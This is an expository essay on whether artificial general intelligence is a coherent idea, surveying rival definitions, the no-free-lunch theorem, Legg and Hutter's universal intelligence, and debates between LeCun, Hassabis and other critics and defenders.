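# Is artificial general intelligence a coherent idea? Generality, training data and learning from the world

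## What is meant by artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do, or to learn to do, a very wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, software that handles one kind of problem, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. People who use the term disagree about how wide the range has to be, how well the machine has to perform, and whether it must already have the skills or only be able to learn them. Two people can therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

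Some critics of artificial general intelligence say that no mind is general, so the term describes nothing. Others say that a program that learns from human writing can never get beyond what the writing contains. Judging these objections takes some knowledge of what people have meant by the term and how current systems get their information.

### Where the term came from

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, traces it to the beginnings of AI in the 1950s and finds that two pioneers of the field understood it differently. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. John McCarthy was more concerned with tasks that a machine had never encountered and that nobody had prepared it for. Later definitions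 of AGI still differ over whether to focus on the skills a machine has, as Minsky did, or on its ability to acquire new ones, as McCarthy did.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off an arms race. He used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition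 without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a theory of the mind than it was, because Gubrud was writing about replacing people at work.

The term caught on only after a second, independent coinage. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalls that he thought this "too edgy", since narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001.) The book described systems that could solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to handle kinds of problems that were unknown to them when they were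 built.

In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains why he didn't choose "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed to him a needless insult to the makers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He acknowledged that the word "general" is also a problem, because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general"; every system solves some kinds of problems better than others. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, therefore did not take "general" to mean "unlimited". This matters because critics sometimes attack the term on that reading.

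### Four families of definition

The most literal approach compares the machine with a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century of studying which test scores rise and fall together. The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. Each counts for 10 per cent of the total, and 100 per cent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Because each ability has a fixed share, vast knowledge can't make up for a lack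 of memory. The system is compared with a single educated person rather than with the combined expertise of all educated people.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by economic work instead. Its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is much harder to satisfy than the human comparison in one respect, since no individual can do most of the jobs in an economy, let alone do them better than the people who hold them, but easier in another, because a system could qualify while lacking abilities that nobody pays for. The charter doesn't list jobs or specify whether manual work counts, but it does require autonomy. The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is less clear about autonomy. According to *Definitional alignment before capability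 alignment* (2026), a paper that sorts and scores definitions of AGI, it leaves open whether performance under a person's prompting is enough.

Chollet defines intelligence rather than AGI, but people often use his definition for AGI. He writes that a system's intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and the measure has to allow for the system's built-in knowledge (its "priors"), its practice, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could know in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. Chollet doesn't simply measure skill because a builder with unlimited data can give a system as much skill as they like. When a person plays chess well, we infer a general ability, because nobody is born knowing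 chess and the player must have learned it using abilities that would be useful elsewhere, but we can't infer the same of a program that engineers wrote to play chess.

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the most abstract definition, also of intelligence rather than AGI: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives observations and a reward in return. An environment is whatever provides the observations and reward, such as a chess game or a bet on two tossed coins. The formal version, universal intelligence, makes no reference to humans and adds up an agent's success across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

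Two questions separate these definitions fairly well.

| Definition | Must the system do the tasks, or learn them? | Which tasks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly do them, though storing new information is one of the abilities under test | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult, without physical skills |
| OpenAI's charter | Do them | Most work with economic value |
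| Chollet | Learn them, from little practice | A scope that the tester chooses; for human-like intelligence, tasks that matter to people |
| Legg and Hutter | Learn them while acting, with early failures counting against the score | Every computable environment |

Legg and Hutter show why it is hard to choose between defining intelligence by what someone can do and by how well they learn. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child adapts faster but the adult can do more. They think the answer depends on the time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately mostly reflects experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of solutions. They take intelligence to be the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

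The choice of definition affects which machines count as AGI. A program built with every professional skill but unable to learn new ones would meet OpenAI's definition for as long as the world's jobs stayed the same, but it would score poorly on Chollet's measure. Chollet's measure would favor a program that learned quickly but knew little, like a bright ten-year-old, even if it couldn't do any job. Two people with these different machines in mind can therefore argue about AGI without disagreeing about any fact.

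### Breadth, level and consciousness

AGI refers first of all to the breadth of a machine's abilities. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human being but can do nothing else, so its level of ability is superhuman while its breadth is close to nil. Superintelligence refers to level as well as breadth, since it means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

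Legg and Hutter use chess to make the same distinction. If the rules changed, they say, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. They then compare Deep Blue with a very crude learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. This program would be hopeless at chess, but their measure ranks it above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere.

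In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind put breadth and level on two sides of a grid, the "Levels of AGI". As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the scheme, a general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is Virtuoso but narrow. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" rung, below Competent. (Calculator software, for all its accuracy, goes in a bottom row for things that are not AI.)

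The grid has five grades of AI performance but only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for this and proposed five degrees of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a "Broad" column between narrow and general. The criticism seems right. If breadth comes in degrees, the question "is it general?" has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies which tasks count and how many of them are enough.

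None of the four definitions mentions consciousness. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious", and Burnell and colleagues look only at what a system can accomplish, not how. Goertzel and Pennachin came closest in the 2000s book, where they asked for a reasonable degree of "self-understanding", but this can be read as something researchers can test. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and ability to monitor them, among ten faculties to measure. A system could do well on such a test whether or not it feels anything.

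### Where a current model gets its information

Much of the current dispute is about large language models. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Information can reach its output in four ways, but only two of them, pretraining and reinforcement learning, change the parameters.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run an enormous collection of text through the model piece by piece. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. Over a very large number of steps, the parameters come to encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and whatever else helps prediction. The collection ends at a date called the knowledge cut-off,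 so pretraining teaches the model nothing written later.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, such as an answer, a computer program or a series of actions on a website, and each attempt receives a score. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates them, or from an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence in terms of this loop of action, observation and reward. A score alone gives little information, because it shows how well an attempt did but not what would have done better, yet it can record something that no text contains.

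A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The prompt, which is the text the user types, can still supply new information, because the model computes its output from both. A document written the same day, or three worked examples of an unfamiliar task, can change the answer completely. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the material remains in the model's input.

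The remaining route is through tools. The software around the model, often called the harness, can search the web, run code or operate a laboratory instrument, and then add the result to the text the model is working from. This lengthens the prompt without changing the model's parameters. A prompt written by a user generally contains things that somebody already knows, but the result of a calculation or measurement may be new to everyone.

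A harness can save notes and reload them a week later, which gives the system a kind of memory outside the parameters. Developers can also use tools during reinforcement learning, or train a later model on records of how people used an earlier one, and in both cases the results end up in a model's parameters. But models usually don't do continual learning, in which experience after release lastingly changes the model itself. In tests from 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

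This makes it harder to say what is being tested. Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of what the system can do at a given task. For game-playing networks, he treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as the skill program. A released language model looks more like the finished network, although his skill programs can have a working memory and adapt to new situations within their task. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this has an awkward result, because the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

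### The two positions

Sceptics argue that human brains are good at certain problems, and that we call them general because those are the problems we notice. They add that nobody has agreed on what else "general" could mean, and that enthusiasts have instead hoped for a machine that understands everything. In their view, existing systems learn from what people have written and recombine it, often impressively, but more computing on the same text adds no new facts about the world.

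Defenders of the idea grant that no finite system can handle everything, but think this does little to undermine it. People learn to fly aircraft and prove theorems, though evolution prepared them for neither, and a machine with a comparable range, they argue, would be general in the sense that matters. Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ, but some are precise enough for a system to fail them, as GPT-5 failed the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. Training text is only a starting point, since a system can also work out consequences that nobody has drawn, run an experiment, read the result and try again. Legg and Hutter wrote that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator" when they objected to intelligence tests in which the subject only answers set questions.

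The sceptical case contains four claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

- The idea is incoherent: no mind could be general, so nothing could ever answer to the name. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this, with the objection that human cognition is "not general in any meaningful way" and so can't serve as the standard. The same paper is friendly to definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks, so its quarrel is with generality and not with machines that learn.
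- The term is undefined. Here the defenders concede a good deal; Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call it "frustratingly nebulous". But people can lack an agreed definition of something that is perfectly coherent.
- The idea is inflated: AGI promises insight that no human could reach or follow. Some of its friends have invited the charge. Gubrud's paper discusses an explosion of intelligence that "transcends our understanding", though as a possible sequel to AGI and not as part of his definition, and one entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) glosses the goal as "the ability to learn anything".
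- Models are bounded by their data, and can't get beyond the information in it. Chollet complained in 2019 that AI systems could not make sense of situations even slightly unlike their training data. The claim at issue now is stronger, since it says that they never will. It concerns a way of building machines, and it would matter just as much if nobody had coined the term AGI. Anyone who says that the data will keep models short of AGI has also granted that AGI means something.

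## Can any mind be general?

Some critics deny that any mind could be general. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast in late 2025. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask when machines will reach AGI.

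At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. A general intelligence is good at every intellectual task, or could become good at any of them.
2. No finite system can manage that.
3. Human beings can't manage it either. They are specialists in the problems that their ancestors had to solve.
4. So "general intelligence" describes nothing, and neither does "artificial general intelligence".

The point about human beings isn't strictly necessary to the argument, because humans are finite systems too. But it answers the obvious objection that "general" only ever meant "as general as we are".

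### Are humans specialists?

Gopnik thinks no single type of intelligence can do everything because abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and make new connections easily, but their fast-changing minds also make them poor long-term planners. She thinks machines face similar limits. This is a good argument against a mind that is the best at everything, but a weaker one against a mind that compromises on each ability to be decent at a great many things, as most adults do.

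LeCun says that people seem general to themselves because they consider only the problems they can think of, while "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, 2025).

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, develops this into a full case. According to the paper, people call humans general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, move around, use their hands and think abstractly. And humanity as a whole can train somebody for almost any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper argues that both reasons are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it.

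The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. It argues that he is good at chess only by human standards, since the best programs beat him easily and it is no longer hard to write one that does. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on the podcast that people are weak at chess because strong play requires searching a huge branching tree of possible moves, and brains have too little memory for it. The paper adds that some animals navigate by echo, which people can't do at a high level.

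The chess example supports the argument less than intended, because it concerns how well humans play, not how many things they can do. Somebody who plays passable chess, cooks, does their own taxes and speaks two languages has a wide range of abilities, even if a chess program would easily beat them. Echolocation is a better example because humans mostly lack it.

Goldfeder and colleagues then set three tests for any definition of AGI. The goal must be feasible, at least in theory. The definition must be internally consistent, so one that claims generality must require it. Progress towards the goal must be assessable with a clear metric. Every definition in their table fails at least one test. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible, because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They call the one from Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because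 it only asks for what an educated adult can do. They also call Chollet's inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They call OpenAI's both inconsistent, because it covers only work with economic value, and unassessable, because the set of tasks keeps growing.

People don't normally use "general" to mean "universal". A general hospital doesn't treat every disease and a general store doesn't sell every product, yet nobody thinks these names are contradictions. A definition of AGI can likewise leave out some tasks. It would have to cover every task, which would make the goal impossible, only if "general" meant "universal".

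The paper anticipates this reply and argues that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is naming its goal, because a wrong idea of generality hides how to reach that goal and tempts researchers to merely imitate people. That may be true, but it would be a reason to pick a different goal, not proof that the current one is incoherent.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to support the claim that no system can be good at everything. David Wolpert published the version for machine learning in the mid-1990s, and Wolpert and Macready proved a version for programs that search for the best solution to a problem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They later summed up the optimisation result in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*: "any two algorithms are equivalent when their performance is averaged across all possible problems."

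A small example shows why the learning version is true. Suppose an unknown rule labels each of three inputs, A, B and C, "yes" or "no", so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C.

| A | B | C | Probability if all rules are equally likely | Probability if constant rules are more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.125 | 0.3 |
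| no | no | yes | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| no | yes | no | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| yes | no | no | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0.3 |

Whatever labels the learner sees for A and B, exactly two rules still fit, and they give C different labels. Any prediction is therefore right under one rule and wrong under the other, so every learner is right for four of the eight rules. A sensible learner, which expects C to match A and B when those two match, does no better than a coin toss, or than a perverse learner that always expects C to differ from a matching pair. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) works through a case of the same size and gets the same expected error of one half.

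The theorem scores a learner only on inputs it hasn't seen. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that including inputs it has seen could mislead, because a learner can reproduce their labels without having learned anything useful.

In the last column of the table, the rules are no longer equally likely. The two constant rules, "always no" and "always yes", each have a probability of 0.3, and the other six share the remaining 0.4. If A and B are both "no", the rules that still fit are "always no", at 0.3, and the rule where only C is "yes", at about 0.067. The chance that C is "no" is therefore 0.3 divided by 0.367, or about 82 per cent. If both learners toss a coin whenever A and B disagree, the sensible one is now right about 73 per cent of the time overall, and the perverse one about 27 per cent. These figures would swap if the two likely rules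 were the ones where A and B agree and C differs.

The theorem shows that no learner can beat chance on average over every possible rule when all the rules count equally, and that a learner with no preference among rules can't generalize from its data. But it doesn't limit how many of the tasks people actually face a single learner could handle, or imply that a specialist will beat a generalist on those tasks.

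Goldfeder and colleagues are right that humans can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions, but almost all the rest contain nothing to learn, so failing at them doesn't reveal a gap that a better mind could fill. For example, a function that sorts things into two groups by 20 yes/no features has to label 1,048,576 combinations of features, so writing it out in full takes 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one in a billion billion of these functions has a description even 100 bits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions. Nearly all of them are therefore long lists without any pattern, and nobody could predict an unseen entry in such a list.

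*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same reply in general terms, treating intelligence as suited to the problems that appear in worlds with regularities, not to all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that a preference for simple rules is enough for learning when the data follow simple rules. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on which problems occur in the world.

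A serious objection to this reply is that nobody can know in advance that the world will stay regular. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the problem with a rule that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit those three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

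Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if experience or evolution taught us to prefer simple rules, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule, in a world that each day kills any creature whose rule gives the wrong answer. After three days, the survivors are all correct about 4, 8 and 11. But if the first generation contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four, because selection can only build on a bias that was there at the start.

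I think the objection is correct as far as it goes, but it isn't an objection to generality.

This is David Hume's problem of induction, and narrow systems face it too. A program that predicts protein shapes assumes that proteins will keep folding as they have in the past.

Ebtekar and colleagues recommend starting with a bias towards short computer programs, rather than concluding that general learners are impossible. The ideal version, Solomonoff induction, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. Its predictions are as good as those of any computable learner, apart from a handicap that can be large against specialists with background knowledge. No real computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. But it shows that a learner can have a bias, as the theorem requires,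 and still learn an enormous range of things.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about energy, which they present as a restatement of the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. This is a separate argument, since the no-free-lunch theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. It also assumes that tasks have little in common, but someone who learns arithmetic for accounting doesn't have to learn it again for physics. The authors accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, and correctly point out that unrelated ones can interfere. Some large models deal with this interference by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. The authors count that as support for specialisation, but the system as a whole can still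 do a wide range of tasks.

### Scoring an agent in every environment

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence uses the same preference for short programs to put a number on generality. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. Multiplying each environment's weight by the agent's expected reward there, and summing (Σ) over all computable environments, gives Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence.

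Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make all agents score the same. The weights also shrink so quickly that all but a finite number of environments together contribute almost nothing. This weakens the claim that the definition is infeasible. Legg and Hutter give a scale with no pass mark, so finite agents can score higher or lower on it without performing strongly in every environment, which would be infeasible. A more practical problem is that no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, so testers can only approximate the score.

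The word "shortest" raises a deeper problem, because a program's length depends on its language, which is set by the reference machine that runs it. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while another earns 0.4 and 0.8. On a machine where the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game takes 5 (real programs are much longer), the maze has a weight of 1/4 and the card game 1/32. The first agent scores about 0.23 and the second about 0.13. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the first scores about 0.08 and the second about 0.21, so the ranking flips even though neither agent has changed.

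In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that for any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They chose a machine whose shortest programs describe worlds that punish any departure from what the agent already does. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, concludes that the measure is highly subjective. Translating between two machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but even 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. So even a definition of intelligence this abstract needs someone to decide which environments count most.

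### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in principle, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He thinks that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

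A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can run any program. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused anything, because humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

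The argument against equating generality with the ability to run any program is the stronger one here. That ability is a very low bar, which an old home computer would clear if it had unlimited memory. It is also different from finding the right program. A machine that tried short programs one after another until one fitted the data could learn a huge range of rules, but the search could take longer than the age of the universe. If this counts as general, the word no longer distinguishes a person from such a machine. A standard that no finite system can meet is also unhelpful, because it doesn't distinguish between systems either. People usually want to know how much a system can learn with a realistic amount of time, memory and practice.

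Hassabis's other argument does bear on that question. LeCun had said that humans are bad at chess, and Hassabis replied that it is amazing that they could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes the related observation in Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were far out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He notes that the children need not be more intelligent than those people were, because they draw on what others have worked out since.

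These examples make it hard to believe that humans can adapt only to the tasks they evolved for. They show that humans can handle a wide but finite range of tasks, much larger than natural selection could have selected for directly. Most defenders of AGI need to show no more than that. The examples don't prove that any individual is general, since no one person invented the 747 and building one took generations of accumulated knowledge. They also leave open LeCun's point about problems we can't imagine.

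### Generality relative to a set of tasks

If "general" doesn't mean "universal", someone has to say which tasks it covers. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint by a single author, turns this into a formal definition. An agent counts as AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing, memory and time. The agent then has to meet nine conditions. The most important for this argument is breadth:

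P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

That is, the agent must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching the pass mark θ on a task drawn at random from the distribution. If δ is 0.05, it can fail on up to 5 per cent of the tasks. The other conditions include learning within a task, carrying skills over to new tasks and keeping to constraints.

Majumdar's central claim is that nobody can say whether an agent is AGI without specifying the distribution of tasks. The claim is sound, but the proof is weak. It compares two distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. A single task is a poor test of breadth. The proof also doesn't establish that the agent meets all nine conditions in the favourable case; doing one task well doesn't show, for example, that earlier practice helped. According to a related theorem, an agent's lowest average score across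 all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. This is correct, but only because one possible distribution consists entirely of that task, and every human would fail the same test.

Several of the stronger claims don't follow from their proofs. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's generality, but the proof only covers changes larger than δ. If the limit is 5 per cent, an agent that fails on 2 per cent of tasks will still pass after any shift of up to 3 percentage points. Only an agent right at the limit could fail after an arbitrarily small change. According to another theorem, on robustness, a guarantee fails as soon as some change to the tasks hurts the agent with any positive probability, but the proof's last step treats 1 as no greater than 1 − δ, which is false unless δ is zero. A guarantee that allows harm on 5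 per cent of tasks still holds when the harm occurs on 1 per cent.

The paper's most dramatic result is that no program can reliably certify AGI in other systems or in itself. This rests on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget, and the paper doesn't justify the step from one to the other. If there were finitely many tasks and the agent had to stop within a fixed time, a tester could in principle run it on each task and calculate the result. Even if the certification result held, it wouldn't make AGI incoherent, just as the idea of a program eventually stopping is coherent even though no program can decide for every program whether it will.

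Majumdar infers that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the tasks, and that predictions of when it will arrive are "category errors". Such claims do need to specify the tasks, and Chollet's definition already does this by measuring skill acquisition over a scope of tasks. But a property can be relative and still be useful. "Waterproof" is a meaningful description of a watch if it comes with a depth, even though every watch leaks if it goes deep enough. Likewise, a forecaster who lists the tasks, the pass mark and the allowed resources has made a prediction that can turn out true or false.

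Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is itself relative to a set of tasks. A system has it if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They choose learning over ready-made skill partly because testing every skill one by one would never end. They also think focusing on learning makes the goal feasible, since a system wouldn't need every skill at once.

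Their proposal may not pass their own tests. Learning speed depends on which skills a tester picks, and they leave open how to decide which tasks beyond the human range are useful. The proposal is also more ambitious than many definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching one well-educated adult, while Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would have to be able to learn to beat humans at everything humans do. Its authors refuse to call this general, but it requires at least as much breadth as most people mean by the word. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. That may well be good engineering advice, but a machine that could learn to do both might still be possible.

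## Does the lack of an agreed definition make the idea empty?

Even if a general mind is possible, the term "artificial general intelligence" might still be too muddled to use. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that some people think it is little more than a marketing term. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) already listed "AGI is ill-defined" among the most common objections the institute heard, and replied that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without precise definitions of either. But some ill-defined terms are useless, so this reply works only if the term's faults are fairly harmless.

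### Four faults a term can have

A term can contradict itself, like "married bachelor", in which case nothing could ever fit it.

A term can have vague borders and still have clear cases. Nobody can name the day a teenager becomes an adult, but a toddler clearly isn't an adult and a forty-year-old clearly is.

Artificial general intelligence has rival definitions, but so does "adult". A biologist may mean someone who can have children, and a lawyer someone over 18. A 16-year-old can be an adult by the first definition and not by the second, and learning more about the 16-year-old won't settle which definition to use.

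A term can also hide a value judgement. Two doctors can agree on every measurement of an 80-year-old's memory and still disagree about whether he is healthy, because they disagree about how well someone that age should remember.

AGI would be incoherent only if the idea contradicted itself, and it does so only if "general" means "universal". The term does have other faults. It is vague, because its definitions rely on phrases like "most work" and "a wide range of tasks". It also has rival definitions, and making them more precise wouldn't make them agree, because Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system can do.

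Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart criticised these value judgements earlier, in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" and "well-being" do. OpenAI's definition implies that paid work matters more than other work. Leaving out physical tasks ranks the mind above the body. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, instead proposed a physical test, in which a machine would have to go into an average American home and make coffee.

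The three authors don't consider such choices a flaw, as long as people make them openly. The choices also don't make the results subjective. Whether a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is a fact, even though nobody can prove that making coffee is the right test.

### Six traps

A larger group, again led by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, wants researchers to stop using AGI as their main goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

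- **Illusion of Consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging Bad Science.** Vague concepts lead to vague experiments, which no result can refute. One group of researchers, for example, took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** Researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones. The paper puts Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence in this category.
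- **Goal Lottery.** Luck, money or prestige decides which goals researchers adopt. The paper's examples include the race for top scores on popular benchmarks.
- **Generality Debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper counts eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to performance that surprises people.
- **Normalized Exclusion.** The field leaves many disciplines and communities out when it chooses its goals.

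These are mostly reasons to choose other goals, and they don't show that the term is empty. Goal Lottery isn't really about definitions, since a benchmark score is a precise goal and people still chase it for bad reasons. Bad science and Generality Debt become less of a problem once somebody states the tasks and the pass mark. The group proposes pursuing many specific goals. If the field needs a single one, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and depends at least as much on values.

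The Illusion of Consensus is the most serious of the six for AGI. A researcher can avoid it by defining AGI, but most people who use the term in public don't define it.

### An essentially contested concept?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a view of privacy as an "essentially contested concept", one whose meaning people will always dispute. On this view, the dispute is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. The phrase comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it to terms from politics, art and morality. He argued that competent people disagree endlessly about how to apply such terms because the terms both describe and evaluate. Their disagreement doesn't mean that anyone is confused.

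*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's idea to AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival camps know that they disagree. The paper leaves open whether the camps also agree on an example, another of Gallie's conditions. Most of them seem to agree on human beings, but LeCun and others who deny that humans are general would reject that example.

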